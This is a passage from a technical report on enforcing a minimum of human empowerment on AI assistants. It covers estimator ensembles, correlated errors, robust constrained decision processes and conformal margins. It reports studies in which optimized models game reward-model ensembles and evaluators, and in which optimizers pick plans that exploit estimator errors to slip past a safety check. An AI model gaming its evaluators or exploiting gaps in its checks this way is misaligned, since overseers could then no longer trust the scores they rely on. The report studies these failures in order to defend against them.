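| Mean | 0.03 | 5.7 | 1% | 7% |
| Minimum | 0.0003 | 0.6 | 40% | 30% |
| Mean minus one spread | 0.0003 | 0.7 | 34% | 27% |

If the members' errors are independent, taking the mean of their estimates reduces both false passes and false rejections. Taking the minimum prevents more false passes, but it acts as an implicit margin of about half a bit, which grows with the size of the ensemble. With ten independent members, the minimum would reject the harmless plan 72% of the time. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, none of the rules meets the earlier target of a 0.05 false-pass rate.

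A single wild estimate can distort the mean. If one member gives 29 bits, as the Donsker-Varadhan estimator can, and the other three correctly give 2, the mean is 8.75 bits and the plan passes, whereas both of the other rules reject it.

Taking the minimum across an ensemble makes sense only if its members use the same scale. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that reward models trained on comparisons can each add a different constant to their scores, making the minimum meaningless. They added a training term that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Contrastive estimates of human empowerment need a similar correction because they also include an unknown constant, but the constant that the members share after correction may still be wrong.

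For decoder bounds, it is better to average the probabilities that the decoders assign and compute one bound from the average than to take the minimum of their estimates. If the distribution of actions is fixed, each estimate is at most the true empowerment, apart from sampling error, so taking the minimum only adds false rejections. In the two-button example, the decoders that assign 99% and 70% to the matching button gave 0.32 and 0.36 bits. Their average assigns 84.5% and gives 0.51 bits, still below the true 0.53.

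Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, averaged decoders this way for agents that learn distinguishable skills. The bound tended to be too low in unfamiliar states, which discouraged exploration, so they rewarded agents for visiting states where the decoders disagreed. An assistant under a floor should instead treat such disagreement as a reason to collect recordings before it acts.

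### What shared error does to the margin

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes correlated errors with a simple model, in which each member's error has a shared part and an individual part. With σ for the standard error of one member and ρ for the correlation between any two, member j's error is

e_j = σ (√ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ_j)

U is a random number common to all members, and ξ_j is a separate one for each. Averaging J members leaves the shared part as it was and divides the variance of the individual part by J:

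variance of the average error = σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

If four members have independent errors of 0.5 bit, their average has a standard error of 0.25 bit. To meet the false-pass target for 2-bit plans, the estimate must be at least 3.89 standard errors above 2 bits, which is 2 + 3.89 × 0.25 = 2.97 bits. The floor already requires 3 bits, so no margin is necessary. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.395 bit and the estimate must reach 3.54 bits, which is a margin of 0.54 bit above the floor. Adding members helps only a little when errors are correlated this strongly (see the table of margins).

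| Members | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 bits | 0.95 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 4 | none | 0.54 bits | 0.79 bits |
| 10 | none | 0.44 bits | 0.76 bits |
| Unlimited | none | 0.38 bits | 0.74 bits |

An ensemble whose members' errors have a correlation of ρ can be no better than 1/ρ independent estimators, however many members it has. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is two.

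The spread between members doesn't reveal the errors they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that disagreement measures only the part of the error that members don't share, which averaging mostly removes. When four members have independent errors of 0.5 bit, their typical spread is 0.5 bit and the error of their average is 0.25 bit. At a correlation of 0.9, the spread falls to 0.16 bit while the error of the average rises to 0.48 bit, so a margin based on the spread gets smaller even though the estimate is less accurate.

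Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the members' outputs alone can detect shared error. Suppose all four members estimate 3.2 bits. The person may really have 3.2 bits, or may have 2 bits while every member is 1.2 bits too high. The outputs are identical either way, so the designer needs outside information to tell the two cases apart.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a language model trained on the average of n reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the reward models are independent draws from a training process whose results are right on average, which rules out shared errors. New random seeds may provide independent draws, but they don't make the process right on average if every run learns from the same misleading data.

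### Evidence from reward models

Most experiments on optimizing against an ensemble use reward models. The results apply only partly to floors, because the language model in these experiments maximizes a score, whereas a floor only requires an estimate to stay above a threshold. The experiments do show whether an optimizer can find errors that all members of the ensemble share.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) obtained encouraging results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained much smaller models to imitate its preferences, sometimes with 25% of the labels flipped to simulate human disagreement. The five members of each ensemble had the same pretrained base and training data and differed only in their random seeds.

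In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the ensemble picked the one it scored highest. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the true score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, using the mean of the models' scores still led to overoptimization, where the true score fell as the number of answers grew. Using the minimum score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean, prevented this.

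When Coste and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model's behavior. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less favorable conclusion. For each task and model size, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. They then used one reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries and scored its choice with the others. With the largest models, an average summary scored 0.67. The chosen summary scored 2.88 on the model that picked it, 2.63 on models with the same pretraining and 2.35 on models with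 different pretraining. Models with the same pretraining therefore repeated about half of the 0.53-point excess of the first score over the last.

Separate pretraining also made better ensembles. Summaries chosen by the mean score of five separately pretrained reward models beat the original language model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87% for five models with shared pretraining and 85% for single models. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences determined which summaries were better, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. Using the minimum score instead of the mean made less difference, giving 88% for separately pretrained models.

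Even the separately pretrained ensembles failed when every member rewarded the same habits. An assistant trained for helpfulness gave about half its answers as lists, although only 8% of the preferred answers in the training data were lists. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, while those from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization had pushed the outputs far from the training data, where all the members extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

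Evaluators built on models from different developers can still share errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, using four evaluators built on Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward was the evaluators' average confidence that the model's answers were correct. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's score kept rising, because the model had found phrasings that most of the evaluators endorsed even when the answer was wrong. In a version with a single evaluator, showing that evaluator the true answer for 1% of the prompts largely prevented the collapse in accuracy.

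Using models from different developers helps so little because their errors are still correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could never raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

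The correlations can be higher when models estimate numbers, which is closer to what an empowerment estimator does. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested up to 15 models on rough estimates of unknown quantities. If the errors were independent, averaging 15 models would reduce the bias to about a quarter of its size, but on three of the four data sets it fell by at most 4%.

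If the errors of empowerment estimators had a correlation of 0.77, adding estimators to the ensemble could not bring the margin in the running example below 0.71 bits. More accurate models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that their errors are more strongly correlated.

More sophisticated ways of combining the outputs have helped little. The methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. When Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to mathematics problems, no rule for combining the scores reliably beat the plain mean at finding correct answers. This was a weak test because the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems.

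### Errors that empowerment estimators are likely to share

The estimators of a person's empowerment in an ensemble may all rely on the same model of how that person behaves. If they all used the language model from *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, for example, each would overestimate the influence of a programmer whose habits that model predicted poorly. Retraining the rest of each estimator would not remove this error.

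The remedy is to vary the human model. *AssistanceZero* (2025) compares several kinds of human model, including a formula in which people usually pick the better action, networks that imitate recorded people, and a planner guided by such a network. It trains an assistant with each model and tests that assistant with all the others. A designer could similarly check whether a plan still meets the floor when the human model changes. Assigning people's actions at random during tests avoids the problem altogether.

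The estimators in an ensemble may also share a mistaken choice of which outcomes to count. Ten estimators that use the same precise camera would all count eight possible positions of a mug as 3 bits of empowerment, even if every door were locked. The designer needs estimators that count different things, such as the rooms the person can enter, and should ask different people to list the outcomes for each one.

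Averaging is the wrong rule for ensemble members that count different outcomes. If three camera-based estimators each give 3 bits and one that counts accessible rooms gives zero, the mean is 2.25 bits, so a floor of 2 bits would allow the plan. Each kind of outcome should have its own floor.

The choice of pretrained model may influence what an estimator treats as a meaningful option. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models built on Llama favored words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favored words about love and relationships. The difference persisted when both were trained on the same 77,000 preferences. In these experiments, training on about 100,000 preferences closed the gap between the two, but models built on Qwen still differed. An ensemble that uses a language model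 to list a person's goals should therefore include more than one base model.

Finally, all members may lack data on the same situations, such as life with the workshop locked. Only recordings of those situations fix the cause; giving each member a different sample of the existing recordings doesn't help. Members with different architectures may extrapolate differently and so reveal the gap, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results show that agreement doesn't prove safety.

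### Measuring shared error

A designer can start without ground truth by applying Eisenstein and colleagues' test to plans. An optimizer searches for a high-reward plan that meets the empowerment minimum according to one estimator, and other estimators then evaluate the same plan. If estimators that share the first one's human model also give 3 bits but those with a different human model give 2, the human model is probably the source of the error. The test can't detect an error that all the estimators share.

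To find errors that the ensemble's members share, testers have to count the options a person can really reach under the optimized plans. They can then subtract the true empowerment from each member's estimate and average the differences to see whether the ensemble as a whole is too high. If every member overestimates empowerment by 1 bit under every optimized plan, the errors don't vary, so only their average reveals the problem.

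The variation shows how much averaging the ensemble's members helps. Suppose each of four members has a standard error of 0.5 bit on these plans, and their average has a standard error of 0.395 bit. The ratio of the variances is 0.25/0.156, or 1.6, so averaging the four reduces the variance as much as averaging 1.6 independent estimators would. The designer should base the margin on the measured 0.395 bit, not on the spread between members.

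Mistakes in the count can look like shared error. If the testers' count has a standard error of 0.3 bit, four members with independent errors will appear to have an average error of 0.39 bit instead of 0.25, almost what a correlation of 0.5 would produce. Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two counts whose mistakes are unrelated. For each count, the designer measures the ensemble's error on every plan and subtracts the average error across plans. The designer then multiplies the two results for each plan and averages the products over many plans. The counting mistakes cancel in this average, which gives the variance of the ensemble's own error.

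Setting a formal limit on the shared error takes a lot of data. In Afrin and Shihab's test on mathematics problems, 80 pairs of answers were far too few for a useful guarantee, and they estimate that about 100,000 would be needed. Few designers could have people count their options that often, so a realistic test can give only a rough estimate of the shared error.

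## Uncertainty sets and robust constrained Markov decision processes

Checking a plan against an ensemble of a few trained models misses any error that they all share. A robust constraint must instead hold for every model that the data don't rule out, including models that nobody has trained. These models form the uncertainty set. Suppose a person has 16 actions, each meant to bring about a different outcome, and the estimated chance that an action slips to some other outcome is 10%, based on recordings. If slip rates from 8% to 12% are consistent with those recordings, the set contains a model for every rate in that range.

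Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, define a robust constrained Markov decision process as one in which both the reward and the limits refer to the worst model in the set. With U for the set and P for a model in it, a robust empowerment floor reads

maximize min over P in U of J(π, P), subject to min over P in U of E(π, P) ≥ c

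The transition model that gives the lowest task reward may not be the one that gives the person the least empowerment. To check the empowerment floor, the designer also has to recalculate the person's empowerment under other transition probabilities, so a network that only outputs a number of bits is not enough.

In return, the protection doesn't weaken as the optimizer searches longer. A statistical margin on a single estimate has to grow with the number of plans, but if the set contains the true model, the worst-case calculation covers every plan at once. An exercise in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) states that the chosen policy does at least as well as its calculated worst case with at least the probability that the set contains the true model.

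### Worst cases state by state

Finding the worst model can be very hard, even for a fixed policy. Grand-Clément proves this by showing that it can amount to deciding whether a network has a tour that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start, a classic intractable problem. The difficulty comes from links between states. If the same unknown quantity affects what happens in two rooms, a value that is bad for the person in one room may be good for them in the other, so the worst case has to be calculated for all rooms together.

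Rectangularity removes those links. A set is rectangular if the worst case in one state places no restriction on the worst case in any other. Let h(s) be a fixed score for state s, and let v(s) be the lowest discounted total of scores that the person could get from s onwards. Then

v(s) = h(s) + γ × min over P_s in U_s of Σ P_s(s′) v(s′)

where U_s holds the possible transition probabilities out of s, given how the assistant and the person act there. A computer can start from any guess for v and apply the equation repeatedly. Each pass shrinks the largest remaining error by at least the factor γ.

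The drawback of a rectangular set is extra caution. Suppose a lift waits upstairs with an unknown probability between 30% and 70%, and a person is equally likely to start on either floor. The person then finds the lift on their own floor half the time, whatever the probability is. But a rectangular set allows the lift to be upstairs 70% of the time when the person is downstairs, and only 30% of the time when the person is upstairs. The calculated chance of finding it is then 30%, although no single probability gives that result. The slip rate does not cause this problem if the same interval applies everywhere, because a higher rate is worse for the person in every room.

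### When no price is right

Ordinary constrained training relies on the Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable penalty weight on violations. This works well when strong duality holds, meaning that the best result found by adjusting the weight equals the best result any policy can achieve within the limit. Ma and colleagues prove that strong duality can fail under a robust constraint, with a two-state example that can be checked by hand.

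The same example can be recast with an assistant that can open a locked workshop for a person. While the workshop is locked, the assistant earns 1 point per step. While it is open, the assistant earns nothing and the person earns 1 point. The workshop always locks again after one open step. At each locked step, the assistant tries to open it with probability x, and the attempt fails with an unknown probability between 25% and 75%. Each step counts half as much as the one before, and the person's discounted total must be at least 0.1.

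With a known failure rate, the two totals always add up to 2, because either the person or the assistant scores 1 in every step and 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Each point the person gains is therefore a point the assistant loses. When the failure rate is uncertain, the worst case for the task is a lock that usually opens, and the worst case for the person is a lock that usually sticks, so the person's gains and the assistant's losses no longer trade off at a constant rate.

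| Chance x of trying to open | Task reward, worst case | Person's score, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.45 | 0.22 |

The right choice is x = 0.42. But if the weight on the person's score is below 2.45 points per unit, the assistant does best by never opening the workshop, and if it is higher, the assistant does best by always trying to open it. At exactly 2.45, both extremes have a value of 2.00, and the right choice has a value of 1.97. Training that adjusts the weight would therefore tend to alternate between locking the person out and giving up more reward than necessary.

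The gap here is small: the Lagrangian method gives 1.755, and the attainable value is 1.727. Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap, 21/22, but they calculate it for a required score of 1, when the person can never score above 0.22. They also point out that a gap doesn't prove that every Lagrangian algorithm fails to converge.

The assistant could also earn the 1.755 by flipping a weighted coin once, at the start. With a 55% chance it would never open the workshop, and otherwise it would try to open it at every opportunity. The person's expected score would be 0.1, as required, but more often than not the person would be locked out permanently, which a floor is supposed to prevent.

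### Rectified Robust Policy Optimization

The method that Ma and colleagues propose, RRPO, does without a price. It keeps a target for the task reward and repeats the following steps:

1. Calculate the worst-case totals of the reward and of each constrained quantity under the current policy.
2. If a constrained quantity falls short of its limit by more than a tolerance δ, adjust the policy to raise that quantity and ignore the reward.
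3. If the limits hold but the reward is more than δ below its target, adjust the policy to raise the reward.
4. If everything is within δ, save the policy and set the target to the reward it earned.

Each adjustment multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ/(1 − γ)), then rescales the probabilities. Q is the worst-case total that follows the action, and η is the step size. In the workshop, an assistant that starts with x just above 0 would violate the limit and raise x until the person's score came within δ of 0.1. The published pseudocode shows no change to the policy in step 4, so a policy that passes once would keep passing forever. An implementation has to add an update towards higher reward there.

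RRPO's guaranteed limits on lost reward and constraint violation shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, but only down to a remainder proportional to the diameter of the uncertainty set, which is the largest difference between the transition probabilities of any two models in it. The guarantee therefore permits larger violations when the designer is more uncertain. An earlier version of the paper omitted this remainder, and Ma and colleagues corrected it after a public discussion of the manuscript. They compare RRPO with a method by Kitamura and colleagues that has no remainder but needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε⁴ for an accuracy of ε, against 1/ε² for RRPO. At ε = 0.01, that is 100 million rounds against 10,000, ignoring constants. The slower method may still be the better choice for a floor that has to hold.

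The proof also assumes that every policy visits every state with some minimum probability, even under its worst-case model. One can satisfy this assumption in a simulator by starting episodes in random states, but satisfying it with real people would mean regularly putting somebody in the situations that the floor is meant to prevent.

The experiments are small. In a four-by-six grid world, an agent could take a short path past obstacles or a longer one away from them. It trained on ground that wasn't slippery and was tested on ground that was. RRPO learned the longer path, while CRPO, the non-robust method it builds on, took the short one. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, Ma and colleagues added a speed limit and then raised gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003. Both methods reached the goal under normal gravity, but RRPO broke the speed limit much less under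 stronger gravity. On a simulated running robot with an energy limit, RRPO earned more reward within the limit than a robust method that used a Lagrange multiplier. A robust method with no constraint scored highest but exceeded the limit.

### Fuz-RL and the average that replaces the worst case

In *Fuz-RL*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid searching for a worst-case model. They sort the possible models into bands by their distance from the learned one and train a network to weight the bands. They then combine the bands' predictions with a Choquet integral, a kind of average in which a group of bands can have more weight than the sum of its members' weights. The parameter λ controls this extra weight. When λ is positive, the result equals the lowest ordinary average over a family of weightings, so sorting a few numbers replaces the minimization. They prove that this solves the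 robust constrained problem if the family stays inside the uncertainty set and contains the worst cases for both reward and cost.

The paper's implementation doesn't seem to achieve this. Its weights come from a softmax, so they add up to 1, and the equation that determines λ then has zero as its only solution. By the paper's definitions, λ = 0 gives an ordinary probability measure, and so an ordinary weighted average. Under that average, the person can fall far below the floor in the worst band if the other bands make up for it.

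Fuz-RL still helped in the experiments, perhaps because it trains on disturbed states. Wan and colleagues added it to three existing methods and tested them on balancing a pole and flying a quadrotor, with noise in the observations, the actions or the physics. Violations became less frequent in 29 of 36 comparisons, stayed the same in five and rose in two, but they often remained common. When one method flew a quadrotor along a path with disturbed actions, for example, the violation rate fell only from 81% to 64%. Fuz-RL worked best with more than one band but fewer than 25.

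### Why empowerment doesn't fit the standard form

RRPO and Fuz-RL constrain a total of scores, such as 1 for each step above a speed limit. Uncertainty in the model affects how often the agent gets each score, but not the score for a given event. A designer could turn empowerment into such a score by calculating it once for each state with the learned model. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes a similar setting, in which an agent with a fixed model seeks the states with the highest capacity. But empowerment depends on the transition probabilities, so keeping its value fixed removes part of the uncertainty that the robust constraint was meant to cover.

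The 16 actions show how much this matters. If an action slips with probability e, and a slip leads to any of the other k − 1 outcomes with equal probability, the capacity is

C(e) = log2 k − H(e) − e log2(k − 1)

where H(e) = −e log2 e − (1 − e) log2(1 − e). The second column gives the result for k = 16, and the third gives the number of perfectly reliable options that would be worth as many bits.

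| Slip rate | Capacity | Equivalent reliable options |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 bits | 16 |
| 5% | 3.52 bits | 11.5 |
| 10% | 3.14 bits | 8.8 |
| 12% | 3.00 bits | 8.0 |
| 15% | 2.80 bits | 7.0 |
| 20% | 2.50 bits | 5.6 |

Suppose the learned model has a slip rate of 10%, which gives this room a frozen score of 3.14 bits, and the uncertainty set extends to 15%. The worst-case calculation can raise the probability that the person moves to other rooms, but it uses 3.14 bits for this room under every model. A plan that keeps the person here therefore passes a 3-bit floor, even though their empowerment is only 2.80 bits under one of the models in the set. If the score is recalculated for each model, the plan meets the floor only when the uncertainty about the slip rate is at most two percentage points.

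### Computing the worst-case capacity

The proper calculation looks for the channel in U_s with the lowest capacity:

min over P_s in U_s of C(P_s) ≥ c

This is manageable because capacity is convex in the channel, meaning that the capacity of a mixture of two channels is never more than the same mixture of their capacities. *Simple algorithm for computing the communication complexity of quantum communication processes* (2015) explains that this holds because mutual information is convex in the channel for any fixed distribution of actions, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. If the set is also convex, so that it contains every mixture of its members, any local minimum the search finds is a global minimum. A program can find the person's best distribution of actions with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, move the channel a small step in the direction that lowers the mutual information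 for that distribution, and repeat.

The worst slip also follows from convexity. Suppose the uncertainty set lets each action lose up to 12% of its probability to other outcomes, in any pattern. Relabelling the actions and outcomes together doesn't change the capacity. Averaging over all relabellings spreads the lost probability evenly across the other outcomes, and by convexity this can't raise the capacity. The worst case is therefore an even 12% slip, which gives a capacity of 3.00 bits.

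If the constraint is on a discounted total instead of each state, the capacity can go inside the earlier equation:

v(s) = min over P_s in U_s of [C(P_s) + γ Σ P_s(s′) v(s′)]

Grand-Clément treats the search for the worst model as its own decision process, in which the score in each state may depend on the transition probabilities chosen there. The work doesn't discuss empowerment, but one-step empowerment fits this form. For a given v, the bracket is a convex function plus a linear one, so it remains easy to minimize.

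Information theorists have studied the same quantity since the 1950s. Blackwell, Breiman and Thomasian (1959), in *The Capacity of a Class of Channels*, asked how fast a sender can transmit if one code has to work for every channel in a class. The answer, the capacity of the compound channel, is

max over p(a) of min over P in U of I(A; S)

Here the person must choose a distribution over actions, p(a), before learning which model is true. In the robust floor the order is reversed, so the person's choice can depend on the model. The order makes no difference if the set is convex, because mutual information is concave in p(a) and convex in P, and a minimax theorem then allows the maximum over p(a) and the minimum over P to be swapped. The worst-case capacity is then also the influence that the person can count on without knowing which model is true.

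For any fixed distribution of the person's actions, the lowest mutual information over the uncertainty set is at most the worst-case capacity, so the designer can use it as a safe lower bound that is easy to compute. A poor choice of distribution can only cause false rejections.

For a set that isn't convex, *A General Formula for Compound Channel Capacity* (Loyka and Charalambous, 2016) shows that the two orders can give different values. For example, a panel might have four buttons that control two doors. Under one wiring, the first two buttons each open a different door, and the other two open a door at random. Under the second wiring, the pairs swap roles. A person who knows the wiring has 1 bit either way, but one who doesn't has to spread their presses over both pairs and gets 0.5 bit. If the designer makes the set convex by adding all mixtures of the two wirings, the worst case becomes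 a panel on which every button opens its own door 75% of the time, and the capacity drops to 0.19 bit.

In the standard theory, filling in the set this way doesn't change the worst case of a fixed policy, because the quantity being minimized is linear. With capacity, it can lower the worst case. When people know their own homes better than the assistant does, as they often do, the designer should check each wiring separately and leave out the mixtures. The slip rates don't raise this problem, since pressing all 16 buttons equally often is best at every rate.

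### What remains hard

Convexity makes it easier to check whether a policy meets the floor but harder to find one that does. Suppose one assistant connects two buttons each to a different door, and another swaps the connections. Each leaves the person 1 bit of empowerment. An assistant that secretly flips a coin before every press to choose between the two leaves zero. A mixture of two policies that meet the floor can therefore violate it, so the policies that meet it don't form a convex set. RRPO's convergence proof covers fixed scores but not this case.

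A second problem is that capacity over several steps is no longer convex in the one-step probabilities, because the probability of each final outcome is a sum of products of them. The designer can instead put the uncertainty set around the whole channel from action sequences to final outcomes, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon.

The person's behaviour may also be uncertain, and the effect of that uncertainty depends on the measure. If the floor uses effective empowerment and the uncertainty set includes someone who always presses the same button, the worst case is zero bits whatever the assistant does. Heitzig and Potham's measure depends on how reliably the person chooses. In the earlier menu example, no menu meets a 3-bit floor if the set contains both β = 3 and β = 3.5, although a large menu would meet it at β = 3.5 alone. Potential empowerment avoids this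 problem because it already takes the maximum over the person's ways of acting.

### Sizing the set

Designers usually build an uncertainty set from an estimated model and every model within a certain distance of it. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, explain that designers can set this distance with concentration bounds, which limit how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth after a given number of samples. They also show that the difficulty of finding an exact solution depends on how distance is measured. Efficient algorithms exist for the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities (L1) and for the largest absolute difference (L∞). For the distances in between, including the Euclidean distance that Ma and colleagues used, finding an exact solution is at least as hard as comparing a sum of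 roots with a whole number, for which nobody knows an efficient method. Approximate solutions are easy to compute, so this is seldom a practical obstacle for fixed scores.

The number of recordings needed depends heavily on what the designer assumes. If all 16 actions share one slip rate, and 10% of the recorded actions slipped, about 700 recordings bring the 95% upper limit on that rate down to 12%. After 100 recordings the limit is about 16%. At that slip rate the capacity is 2.74 bits, so the plan fails a 3-bit floor.

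Without that assumption, the set has to cover any pattern of slips for each action separately. Moving two percentage points of probability from one outcome to others changes the L1 distance by 0.04. Under a standard concentration bound, that precision requires about 21,000 recordings of each action, or roughly 340,000 in total, for a single state. At 100 actions a day, collecting the data takes a week with the assumption and more than nine years without it. Most designers will have to assume some structure, and the guarantee then depends on that assumption as well as on the data.

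### When the truth lies outside the set

If the true slip rate is just outside the uncertainty set, the person's empowerment falls only slightly below the certified level. For example, if the set includes slip rates only up to 12% and the true rate is 15%, the person has 2.80 bits instead of the certified 3.00.

A wrong assumption about structure can cause a much larger error. Suppose the 16 actions open 16 doors, and a plan locks 12 of them while the model still represents them as unlocked. Those 12 actions now fail every time, which no slip rate near 12% can represent. The person has at most five distinguishable outcomes, counting a door that stays shut, so their empowerment is at most 2.32 bits. A radius large enough to cover this case would also allow any action to fail completely, and then no plan would pass. It is better to add specific scenarios based on what the assistant does, for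 example that any door it has handled may be locked.

A learned model is also least reliable in the states an optimizer steers toward. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) added cautious planning to simulated robots that had already been trained. At each predicted step, an adversary shifted the state within a fixed radius to make it as bad as possible. The planner also cut a prediction short when an ensemble of learned models gave conflicting predictions of the next state.

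A hopping robot performed better under altered physics as the radius grew, and its performance stayed good up to 0.075 but declined at 0.12. For a robot arm, the planner without the ensemble's cut-off did worse than the original policy with no planning, because it exploited errors in the learned model. The adversary's shifts stayed close to the predicted state, so they couldn't correct a badly wrong prediction. An assistant under an empowerment floor would need a similar cut-off, and should refuse a plan when the models' predictions of its outcome diverge.

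## Calibrating and testing the floor on the plans the optimizer chooses

Standard errors, ensembles and uncertainty sets all depend on assumptions about how an estimator goes wrong. A designer can also measure the errors directly, in situations where testers have established the person's true empowerment, and set the margin from those measurements. This margin comes with a guarantee for situations drawn at random, but the guarantee can fail completely for the plans an optimizer chooses, so the designer has to measure errors on those plans too.

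### A margin from held-out errors

Split conformal prediction is the standard way to turn measured errors into a margin. Suppose testers have measured the true empowerment E in 99 situations not used to train the estimator. They compute the error Ê − E in each, sort the errors from lowest to highest, and use the 90th as the margin q̂. The assistant may carry out a plan only if Ê − q̂ ≥ c. In general, with m situations and a tolerated failure rate α, the margin is the k-th lowest error, where k is (1 − α)(m + 1) rounded up.

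If a new situation comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being at most q̂. This guarantee doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed, which removes one weakness of margins based on a multiple of the standard error.

In the running example, where the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 bit, q̂ would be about 0.64 bits. A search through 1,000 plans that really leave the person 2.5 bits would still find about 11 that pass a 3-bit floor with this margin. The counting argument doesn't apply to the plan the optimizer picks from those 11, because that plan wasn't drawn at random.

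Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, build such a margin into the optimization problem itself. Their method, C-MICL, trains a second model û(x) to predict how large the first model's error will be at each point x. It divides each held-out error by û(x) and takes the quantile of these ratios as q̂. For an empowerment floor, the constraint would be

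Ê(x) − q̂ û(x) ≥ c

so the margin is wider where the second model predicts larger errors.

Ovalle and colleagues prove that any solution their method allows satisfies the true constraint with a probability of at least 1 − α. The proof assumes that passing the calibrated check is independent of whether the margin covers the error, both among points that truly satisfy the constraint and among points that violate it. But a violating point can pass only if its error exceeds its margin. The margin therefore covers the error for none of the violating points that pass, whereas the assumption requires it to do so for about 90% of them. The assumption can hold only if no violating point ever passes, in which case the guarantee holds without the theorem. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption could fail if the allowed region favors points where coverage is poor, and call it an unavoidable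 compromise.

C-MICL still did well in their experiments. In one, an optimizer chose the cheapest design for a methane reactor that had to produce a minimum flow of benzene. Over 100 random sets of costs, at least 90% of C-MICL's designs met the true requirement with each of the four types of model used to predict the flow. Ensembles of up to 50 models came close to 90% only when they consisted of neural networks. In another experiment, which required food baskets to be palatable, only C-MICL reached 90%, though the experiment used a neural network's output as the true palatability.

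### Exact coverage with any violation rate

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* proves that coverage on random inputs does not limit how often the optimizer's choice violates the true constraint. The proof uses a square with two important corners, and the example is easy to restate in terms of empowerment.

Suppose a person has 4 bits of empowerment and the floor is 3. The assistant can take away v bits by occupying the workshop and u bits by occupying the kitchen, where u and v each lie between 0 and 1. The true empowerment is 4 − u − v. The estimator ignores the kitchen and outputs 4 − v, so its error is u. If testers calibrate on random plans, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a margin of about 0.9 bit covers 90% of the errors.

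With that margin the estimate has to be at least 3.9 bits, so the assistant may take only 0.1 bit from the workshop. Every task in the example rewards it for taking as much of the workshop as it can. Some tasks also reward it for taking the kitchen. In those tasks it takes the whole kitchen, because the estimator doesn't detect the loss, and the person ends up with 2.9 bits. In the other tasks the assistant does better by leaving the kitchen alone, and the person keeps 3.9 bits. The violation rate is therefore the share of tasks that reward taking the kitchen. That share could be anything from 0% to 100%, while coverage on random plans stays at 90%.

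Raising coverage to 99% makes violations smaller but no less frequent. The assistant takes 0.01 bit from the workshop instead of 0.1, leaving the person with 2.99 bits in the same tasks as before. Testers should therefore record the size of violations as well as their number. The result also doesn't require an estimator that always errs in one direction. If the designer shifts the estimate down by half a bit, it becomes right on average, but the margin shrinks by the same amount, so the assistant chooses the same plans.

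### What happened in three engineering problems

The paper also reports the effect on the methane reactor, on a simulated chemical plant that had to deliver a minimum product flow, and on a model of Hanoi's water network, where every junction needed a minimum pressure. In each case, the optimizer used a learned formula in place of the true constraint, and a simulator then checked its choices. The table shows averages over five runs with 200 objectives each.

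| Problem | Violations without a margin | Violations with a conformal margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Chemical plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The same margins covered between 89% and 94% of random inputs. In six of the 15 runs, adding the margin slightly increased the number of violations. The effect was small partly because the researchers had already fitted the formulas to be conservative at most training points, so the conformal step added little. In two runs the calculated margin was negative.

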